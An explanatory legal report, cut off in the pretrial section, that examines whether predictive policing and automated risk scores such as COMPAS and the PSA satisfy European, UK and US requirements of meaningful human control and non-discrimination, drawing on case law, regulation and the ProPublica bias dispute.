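# Can predictive policing and automated risk assessment meet legal standards of human control and non-discrimination?

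## What the systems do and the two legal tests they face

Predictive policing uses data about past crime to estimate where crime will happen next, or who will commit or suffer it. Courts, prisons and probation services use automated risk assessment to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to miss a court date or offend again. Both use data about a person or place to produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates the chance of a future crime or other event. Officials in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom have used such scores to decide where to send patrols, whom to watch, whom to hold before trial and when to let a prisoner out.

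Statistical risk assessment is older than the computer. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois to identify 21 factors that sorted prisoners by their chances of staying out of trouble. Software made this kind of assessment faster and more widespread, and often made it harder for the people assessed to find out how their scores were calculated. The practice now faces two kinds of legal rule. One requires a person, rather than the software, to make any decision with serious consequences for someone, and the other forbids discrimination. A system has to satisfy both, and meeting one does not count toward meeting the other.

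### Three families of system

Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, without naming individuals. Typically the software divides a map into small cells and ranks them by the number of burglaries or thefts it expects. A commander then decides where to send patrols, and people who live in high-ranked cells encounter more police officers. The Dutch police built a system called CAS, and several German forces bought one called PRECOBS, which forecasts home burglaries. Evidence that these systems reduce crime is weak. When the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated a PRECOBS pilot in the state of Baden-Württemberg, it found only moderate effects on burglary. The police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart stopped using the software because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions.

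Person-based prediction estimates how likely a particular person is to offend, reoffend or become a victim. When police use it, the result is usually a list. Amsterdam's Top400 covers 400 people aged 12 to 24 who have committed no serious offence but whose behaviour the city regards as a nuisance. Officials have used an algorithm, ProKid+, to pick out children up to 16 who might become a risk. Young people on the list receive intensive counselling, and the police keep them and their families under constant watch, even without a charge or conviction.

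The scores used for bail, sentencing, prison and probation are also person-based, but they go to a judge, parole board or probation officer. The person scored has already come before the justice system and normally has a lawyer, a hearing or at least an appeal. Researchers know far more about these scores than about police lists, because anyone with access to court and prison records can check the predictions against them.

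*A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* lists the resulting decisions: whom to surveil, search, arrest, prosecute, punish, imprison or release on parole. It also describes the hope that data will make these decisions effective and free of bias. That hope deserves consideration because police officers and judges have always made predictions about people, mostly in their heads and inconsistently, so the alternative to a score is often a hunch. Critics reply that outsiders cannot check whether the score is any better. *Predictive policing and predictive justice (2026)*, an article in a law and technology journal, criticises the lack of transparency in how developers train, test and validate these systems, and cites research that found bias against marginalised groups.

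### From a record to a decision

An invented probation score shows how the pieces fit together. A probation service takes the files of 10,000 people it once supervised and notes, for each of them, whether the police rearrested that person within two years. A statistician looks for facts in the files that go together with rearrest, gives each a weight, and rounds the weights into points:

| Fact in the file | Points |
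|---|---|
| Under 25 at the time of assessment | 3 |
| Each earlier conviction | 1, up to a maximum of 5 |
| First arrest before the age of 16 | 2 |
| No job | 1 |
| Home in a neighbourhood with many arrests | 2 |

A formula turns the total, *s*, into an estimated probability of rearrest:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.3s - 2.6)}}$$

Each extra point multiplies the odds of rearrest by about 1.35. A man of 24 with four convictions, a first arrest at 17, no job, and a home in one of those neighbourhoods has 10 points, which the formula converts to a 60% chance of rearrest. The service classes 0 to 4 points as "low", 5 to 8 as "medium" and 9 or more as "high". A probation officer sees the word "high" in the man's file and decides whether he must report every week or every month, and whether he must wear an electronic tag.

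A lot of human judgement goes into that one word before the officer sees it. The service chose to predict rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. It also chose the cut-offs, perhaps based on how many people its staff could supervise closely. The word does not show that four in ten people with this man's score stayed free of arrest. On his 25th birthday he loses three points, drops to 38% and becomes "medium", though his conduct has not changed.

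The officer may disagree with the label and choose lighter supervision. Such a departure from the score or its recommendation is called an override. Overrides matter because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer who has sixty files and must write a justification only when departing from the recommendation has a strong incentive to accept the label.

### The human-control test

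Article 36, a British group campaigning against autonomous weapons, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe what a weapon that selected its own targets would lack. In policing and the courts, the requirement means that a person really makes the decision and has the authority, knowledge and information to decide otherwise. Data protection law expresses much the same idea as "meaningful human involvement" or "human intervention".

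The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article expressly includes profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as behaviour, health or finances. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The EU's data protection authorities read the article as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

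When police forces, prosecutors and prisons deal with crime, they come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council, 2016), which each member state must write into national law. Article 11 obliges states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him or her, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, the body responsible for the data. The Directive sensibly omits the exceptions for contract and consent, since a suspect is in no position to bargain. Article 11 also prohibits basing such decisions on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, unless suitable safeguards exist.

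Whether the prohibition applies depends largely on the word "solely". A police force could have an officer sign every printout and argue that its decisions were no longer solely automated. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 joint guidance on the GDPR, a controller cannot avoid the prohibition by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply a system's profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The prohibition does not apply where someone reviews a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding. The EU Court of Justice has since gone further in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, treating the production of a score as itself the decision where someone else draws strongly on it.

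Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the view of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that reviewers need the authority to override the system and confidence that they will not be penalised for doing so. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because a careful officer would often agree with an accurate score. It becomes a problem when the files also contain no evidence that anyone considered the case.

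Britain has since put the idea into statute. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act adds the same definition to the UK's version of the GDPR and to the police rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, where it took full effect on 5 February 2026. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that a given kind of involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

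For now the fullest account of what the words require is draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It concerns the general rules and not the police regime, but the definition is identical, so it is a reasonable guide to both. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
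- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These requirements apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Having people design the system or enter the data is not enough either. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

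The 2025 Act sharpened the definition but relaxed the rule that relies on it. Part 3 of the 2018 Act originally barred police forces from taking any significant decision by automation alone unless the law required or authorised it. That bar now covers only decisions based at least partly on sensitive data. A force may automate other significant decisions if it informs the person, lets them make representations and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention. It may omit these safeguards where an exemption is needed, for example to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, but it must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the parallel change to the general rules as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions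 to a right of challenge with safeguards". The intelligence services face a still weaker test, which requires only that a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision could therefore pass even if the official never opened the file.

The EU has come close to a similar loosening. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped those changes. In *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* (2026), EDRi reported that the data protection part of the package was still before the Council and Parliament in July.

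Regulators enforce Article 22 when no human is involved in the process. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over software that automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some of them. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

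ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, which predates the 2025 Act, describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. An officer or a judge almost always signs the decision, so what happens between the score and the signature needs examining. Practice at that stage varies in every sector, and ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

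Place-based prediction may fall outside these rules, which cover only the processing of personal data. The Dutch police concluded that CAS processes no personal data and that data protection law therefore does not apply to it. The legal scholar Orla Lynskey argues that forecasts about a neighbourhood are personal data, because they affect the people in it and police forces use them to treat those people differently.

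The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. A defendant who objects to a score usually relies on the constitutional right to due process. Because a judge has nearly always made the decision, the argument tends to be about how much weight the judge gave the score and whether the defence could challenge it.

### The non-discrimination test

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. A score that added two points for being Roma would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The European Court of Human Rights does not accept any justification for a difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin, but an authority can justify a neutral rule with unequal effects if it gives good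 enough reasons.

Those reasons must pass a four-step test, which can be illustrated with the neighbourhood item in the invented score. The authority needs a legitimate aim, and preventing reoffending clearly is one. The measure must be suitable, which here means that the item improves the prediction. It must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful alternative would serve the aim as well. Finally, it must be proportionate, meaning that the benefit outweighs the harm to the group. Authorities rarely fail on the aim. Suitability and necessity are harder to show, because doing so depends on validation studies that the authority may never have carried out.

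The neighbourhood item is also a proxy variable, a neutral-looking factor that stands in for a protected characteristic. If people of one ethnic origin live mainly in certain districts, points for the district are largely points for ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity column from the database does not remove this effect, and it can make the effect harder to detect, because comparing results between groups requires knowing who belongs to which.

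In Europe the non-discrimination test has several legal sources. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, ethnic or social origin, religion, disability and age. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, guarantees the Convention's other rights without discrimination. It therefore applies only together with another Convention right, but this is seldom an obstacle because police measures and prison sentences nearly always involve the rights to liberty or private life.

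The Strasbourg court's leading case on indirect discrimination, *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), concerned schools. On the applicants' figures, Roma children in Ostrava were 27 times as likely as other children to end up in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The court did not require proof that anyone had intended this. It accepted statistics as evidence of a disparity, which the state then had to justify. A police force that cannot produce figures on its own risk score would struggle to defend itself in such a case.

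Article 11(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits profiling that results in discrimination against people on the basis of special categories of data. Unlike the rest of Article 11, this paragraph has no exception for cases where safeguards are in place and is not confined to solely automated decisions, so an officer's careful review is no defence. The special categories include ethnic origin, religion and health. They do not include sex, age or poverty, so a claimant alleging discrimination on those grounds has to rely on the Charter, the Convention or national equality law.

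Under US constitutional law, by contrast, unequal results alone do not violate the guarantee of equal protection. The challenger has to prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held this in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C., which Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Court applied this rule to criminal justice in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases which found that killers of white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as killers of Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey because he had not shown that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

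US courts, by contrast, apply their strictest scrutiny to explicit use of race, and in *Buck v. Davis* (2017) the Supreme Court condemned expert testimony that a defendant was more likely to be violent because he was Black. Some federal statutes, notably on employment, cover disparate impact, the nearest US term for indirect discrimination, but no such general rule applies to sentencing. Two points for a neighbourhood would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States unless someone could prove that the designers included them in order to discriminate, while the European Court of Human Rights could require the state to justify them on the basis of statistics showing their unequal effect. Canadian courts are closer to the European position, since the equality guarantee in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not require proof of intent either.

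### How a system can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose the officers who use the invented probation score read every file, meet every person, change three in ten "high" labels and record their reasons. Human control is then not in doubt. But most members of an ethnic minority live in neighbourhoods that add two points, and the score puts 300 in every 1,000 of them in the "high" category, compared with 150 in every 1,000 other people. When the service reruns its old data without the neighbourhood item, the predictions are just as accurate and the 300 falls to 220. The item was therefore unnecessary and fails the justification test, however conscientious the officers were.

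Suppose the service deletes the item and a court accepts its justification for the remaining gap. To save money, the service then connects the score to its tagging system. Anyone with nine points or more gets a curfew the same night, and an officer approves the whole batch in the morning with one click. The score has passed the non-discrimination test, but the curfew decisions fail the human control test because nobody reviewed any of the cases before the curfew began.

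Real cases are messier, and the evidence on them is rarely this complete. Ten of them, from a sentencing score in Wisconsin to a Spanish tool for protecting women from violent partners, show how the two tests work in practice. For each, this report describes what the system did, what the law required of it, what the evidence showed about discrimination and human control, and how the case ended.

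## COMPAS: a sentencing score, a court ruling and a dispute over what counts as bias

The Wisconsin sentencing score is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, built it to help corrections departments supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Staff fill in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns a risk assessment and an assessment of needs such as housing and drug treatment. The risk assessment is a bar chart with scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, any new offence and a new violent offence. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score is a rank within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence.

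The formula that COMPAS uses to turn answers into a score is a trade secret. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) described scores derived from 137 questions in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Northpointe told them that the formula took account of education and employment but would not disclose the calculation. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, equivant wrote that most of the 137 questions serve the needs assessment and that the risk score "has six inputs only". *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports one attempt to reconstruct the formula from public records. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated.

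### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dismissed charges when setting the sentence, up to the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two offences Loomis had admitted.

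Loomis's pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart with high scores on all three bars. It also had a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

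Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the case reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court considered three arguments, all based on the constitutional right to due process.

Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose weights were secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report the defence never saw. The court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and Judge Horne had the same copy of the COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had twelve earlier arrests. Loomis could correct a wrong answer and argue that the score did not fit him.

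That reasoning deals only with errors in the answers. Loomis could not check whether the software had combined correct answers correctly, or whether twelve arrests deserved the weight they got. The court could not settle these questions either, because Wisconsin had never validated COMPAS on its own offenders. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. New York had found satisfactory accuracy in 2012, but a 2007 review for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. California's own 2010 study measured the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect scale would give 1. The general risk scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard, and the violence scale fell below it.

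Loomis also claimed a right to an individual sentence, since COMPAS describes groups. The Department of Corrections' own guidance partly supported him. According to that guidance, someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that a sentence determined by a score would raise a due process problem, but held that a judge who weighs the score along with other factors simply has more information. They expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit the rest of the evidence, as the department expected its staff to do in about 10% of cases.

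Loomis's remaining argument concerned sex. Because the COMPAS method is secret, the parties could not agree on how the software uses it. Loomis thought being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said the software compares each person with others of the same sex. The court found no violation either way. It reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that Judge Horne relied on his sex.

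Data from Broward County, Florida, support the point about accuracy. The county did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, and 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high score therefore overstated the women's risk. Accuracy does not always justify a rule that treats the sexes differently, however. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics about young men and drinking. The Court decided *Craig* on equal protection grounds. Loomis had made no such claim, so the Wisconsin court did not have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to a risk score.

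The sentence stood, but the court put limits on COMPAS. Judges may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor on community supervision. They must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must set out these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

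- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- the comparison group is a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
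- the company developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to review his case. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described the case as being about a judge who considers a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

### Do written warnings keep the judge in control?

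A judge has the authority to depart from a score, and the duty to give independent reasons helps because it puts the reasoning on the record, where an appeal court can examine it. The weakness is that the judge may know too little about the system. Under the ICO's draft guidance in the UK, a reviewer should understand a system's logic, limits and risks. A Wisconsin judge learns from the cautions that the logic is secret and that some studies have raised doubts about the scores of minority offenders, but not how large an error might be or whether to treat an 8 as a 6.

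The independent reasons also overlap with the risk scores, which rest largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's guide. Judge Horne cited Loomis's history and his record on supervision as reasons against probation, then treated the high scores as reinforcement, although they largely reflected the same facts. A judge in this position can count a defendant's record twice while believing that a second source has confirmed the first.

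Judge Horne later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded from the record that he had given it little or no weight. He may well have been right, but nobody can test this. The court also acknowledged that he had passed sentence without knowing of the five cautions. In later cases, it ruled, judges may consult the score on whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not on whether to send the offender to prison. These are nearly the same question for a defendant who faces either probation or prison.

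Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations about the opinion. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She noted that the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on how COMPAS works, then repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers and received few answers. Her rule comes closer to meaningful human control because judges would have to show some understanding of the tool rather than just receive a notice about it. But trade secrecy would have limited what they could learn. The best evidence on how far judges follow scores in practice comes from pretrial decisions.

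### What ProPublica found in Broward County

The third caution drew partly on an investigation ProPublica had published seven weeks before the ruling. Angwin and colleagues opened with two arrests. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them, and she received a score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had stolen tools from a shop and received a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

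ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. A check of 400 matches found errors in 3.75%. They defined reoffending as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. To compare the score's errors, they used the 7,214 people with two years of data and counted every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

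The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants, with some of the percentages calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
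| Low score, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It relies on the last row of the table, where a medium or high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's choice of samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the choice by saying that one of its models needed a full two years of data on each person and another could allow for shorter periods.

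Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers with no stake in COMPAS, supported the company's position in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), which reanalysed 5,278 of the Broward cases. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. The scores ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. The researchers also objected that Northpointe had designed the scales for people on supervision after conviction, not for defendants awaiting trial. This criticism is fair, but it applies as much to the county, which used the scales for defendants awaiting trial, as to the journalists.

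Yet the table published by Flores and colleagues reproduces the finding they set out to refute. Among defendants with no new arrest, 42% of Black and 22% of white defendants had a medium or high score. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the figures fell to 14% and 5%, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger one in proportion.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in the two-year file, which left out people whose follow-up was too short only if they had no new arrest. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45% but hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same records to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else and, according to its subtitle, found evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

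### The arithmetic behind the dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they measured different things. ProPublica calculated the share of people with no new arrest who had been scored as higher risk, while Northpointe calculated the share of people scored as higher risk who had a new arrest. When two groups have different rearrest rates, a score that gives them equal results on Northpointe's measure will usually give them unequal results on ProPublica's.

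Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them will have a new arrest. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of those people who have a high-risk label. The number of correct labels is then *dpN*. Let *v* be the precision, the share of all high-risk labels that are correct. The total number of labels is *dpN/v*, and the number of wrong ones is *dpN*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

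$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times d$$

Suppose a score has 60% precision and a 60% detection rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A and only 30% of group B will be arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, people with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 300 |
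| Wrong labels | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score performs identically in both groups by Northpointe's standard, and it labels the same share of reoffenders high-risk in each. But people in group A who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group. This happens even if the formula leaves out race, because the groups reoffend at different rates.

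The Broward figures fit the same equation. It gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, matching the table. If Black defendants had the same base rate as white defendants, with their own precision and detection rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in recorded arrests.

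The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) and showed that a score with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the base rates differ. Independently, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If each score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the groups cannot have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, unless their base rates are identical or the score predicts perfectly.

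Chouldechova still showed how COMPAS could lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average gap in punishment between groups, among people who will not reoffend, equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If every medium or high score in Broward had added a year in custody, Black defendants with no new arrest would have served an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8. Even after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false high-risk label were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. If a high score led to treatment instead of custody, the same gap in false positive rates would have quite different consequences.

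The theorems rule out only exact equality, which a court would rarely require. Chouldechova found that a wide range of error rates becomes possible once precision may differ slightly between the groups. The drawbacks depend on how the error rates are brought closer together. In the worked example, lowering group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping precision at 60% would cut its detection rate from 60% to about 26%, so the score would miss about three in four of the group's reoffenders. Chouldechova suggested that it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for instance by setting a separate high-risk cut-off for each group.

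A more basic problem is that all the studies of Broward County measure arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that half the people in both group A and group B reoffend, but that police catch every reoffender in A and only three in five in B. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 30%, as in the example, and a score that matched those records perfectly would still count 200 reoffenders in group B as non-reoffenders. Flores and colleagues themselves attribute the difference in base rates to defendants' behaviour and to the criminal justice system. Nobody knows how much each contributes, and this matters more to whether COMPAS is fair than the choice between the two statistics.

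### Which measure the law follows

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection follows neither definition of bias. Under *Washington v. Davis* and *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a defendant has to prove a discriminatory purpose, and race is not one of the COMPAS questions. A gap of 45% to 23% is evidence of an effect, as was the death penalty study that the Supreme Court found insufficient in *McCleskey*. A Black defendant would need proof of intent, such as evidence that officials kept a question because it raised Black people's scores. Trade secret protection for COMPAS makes such evidence harder to find.

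For almost sixty years, federal regulations offered another route. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, as many police forces and corrections departments do. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but from 1966 the Justice Department's regulations also prohibited methods with a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, so a defendant with ProPublica's figures had to rely on the federal government to act on them.

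The government has now given up that power. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations in a final rule effective 10 December. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the department issued the rule without the usual public notice and comment. It also notes a tension between the rule and the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The U.S. Department of Transportation made the same change to its regulations in 2026.

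The Department of Justice argued that liability for unintended effects pushes organisations to treat racial groups differently to even out the results, and that the Constitution forbids this. The objection has some force for risk scores. Separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants would narrow the gap in false positives, but they would also use race explicitly, which US courts subject to their strictest scrutiny. A state could avoid this problem with less drastic remedies, such as dropping a question that adds little accuracy or no longer using the score for decisions about custody.

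In Europe the two statistics would matter at different stages of the same case. A claimant could use the disparity in ProPublica's error rates, or simply the gap between the 59% and 35% who had a medium or high score, to require the authority to justify using the score. The authority could then cite equal precision in its defence, since it helps to show that the score is suitable for predicting reoffending in both groups. It would be harder for the authority to show that the score is necessary. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. The 2018 study that equivant criticised reported nearly the same accuracy as COMPAS using two questions. The company replied that the researchers had probably built and tested their short scale on the same data, which makes a scale look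 more accurate than it is.

Even if the short scales are as good as they look, they would not close the racial gap in error rates, because the same arithmetic applies to any score with equal precision across racial groups. But unlike COMPAS, the short scales are public. The evidence is therefore stronger against the secrecy of COMPAS than against its unequal error rates.

### Auditing a score and auditing a judge

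Researchers could dispute whether COMPAS was biased in Broward County only because its scores were on record. One records request produced two years of predictions on a common scale, and within months rival researchers were testing them against the same outcomes. Judges' private estimates of risk leave no comparable record. An auditor who had the formula could also change one answer, recalculate thousands of scores and see exactly how that answer affects each group, which is impossible with judges' decisions. Supporters of risk scores therefore argue that they make discrimination easier to detect and correct. Flores and colleagues add that the existing system may be biased against poor minorities, that decades of research have found statistical tools more accurate than unaided professional judgement, and that a flawed score could still be an improvement.

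The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the conditions for a good audit are often missing. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and even there it obtained the scores but not the formula. An audit also needs records of defendants' race and of what happened after they were scored. In the United States, the new Title VI rule weakens the incentive to carry out an audit, and the Department of Justice cited the cost of such impact analyses as one reason for the change. An audit of the score also covers only part of the decision. A judge might follow high scores for Black defendants and override them for white ones, and a researcher could discover this only by comparing the scores with the judge's decisions.

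## Pretrial risk scores: what judges do with the advice they are given

Researchers have made that comparison most often for bail. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what terms. Courts make many of these decisions, and within a year or two their records show who missed a hearing and who was arrested again. Researchers have also run randomised trials of one bail score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in which judges saw the score only in cases chosen at random. These trials come close to directly testing whether the person who receives a score controls the outcome.

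### What the PSA measures

Arnold Ventures, a US foundation, developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts can use free of charge. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date and one for the chance of a new arrest. It also flags people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent offence. *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts to use the tool, lists the nine factors behind these results: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any other pending charge, and six facts about earlier convictions, missed court dates and time in custody. The tool does not use race, sex, employment or address.

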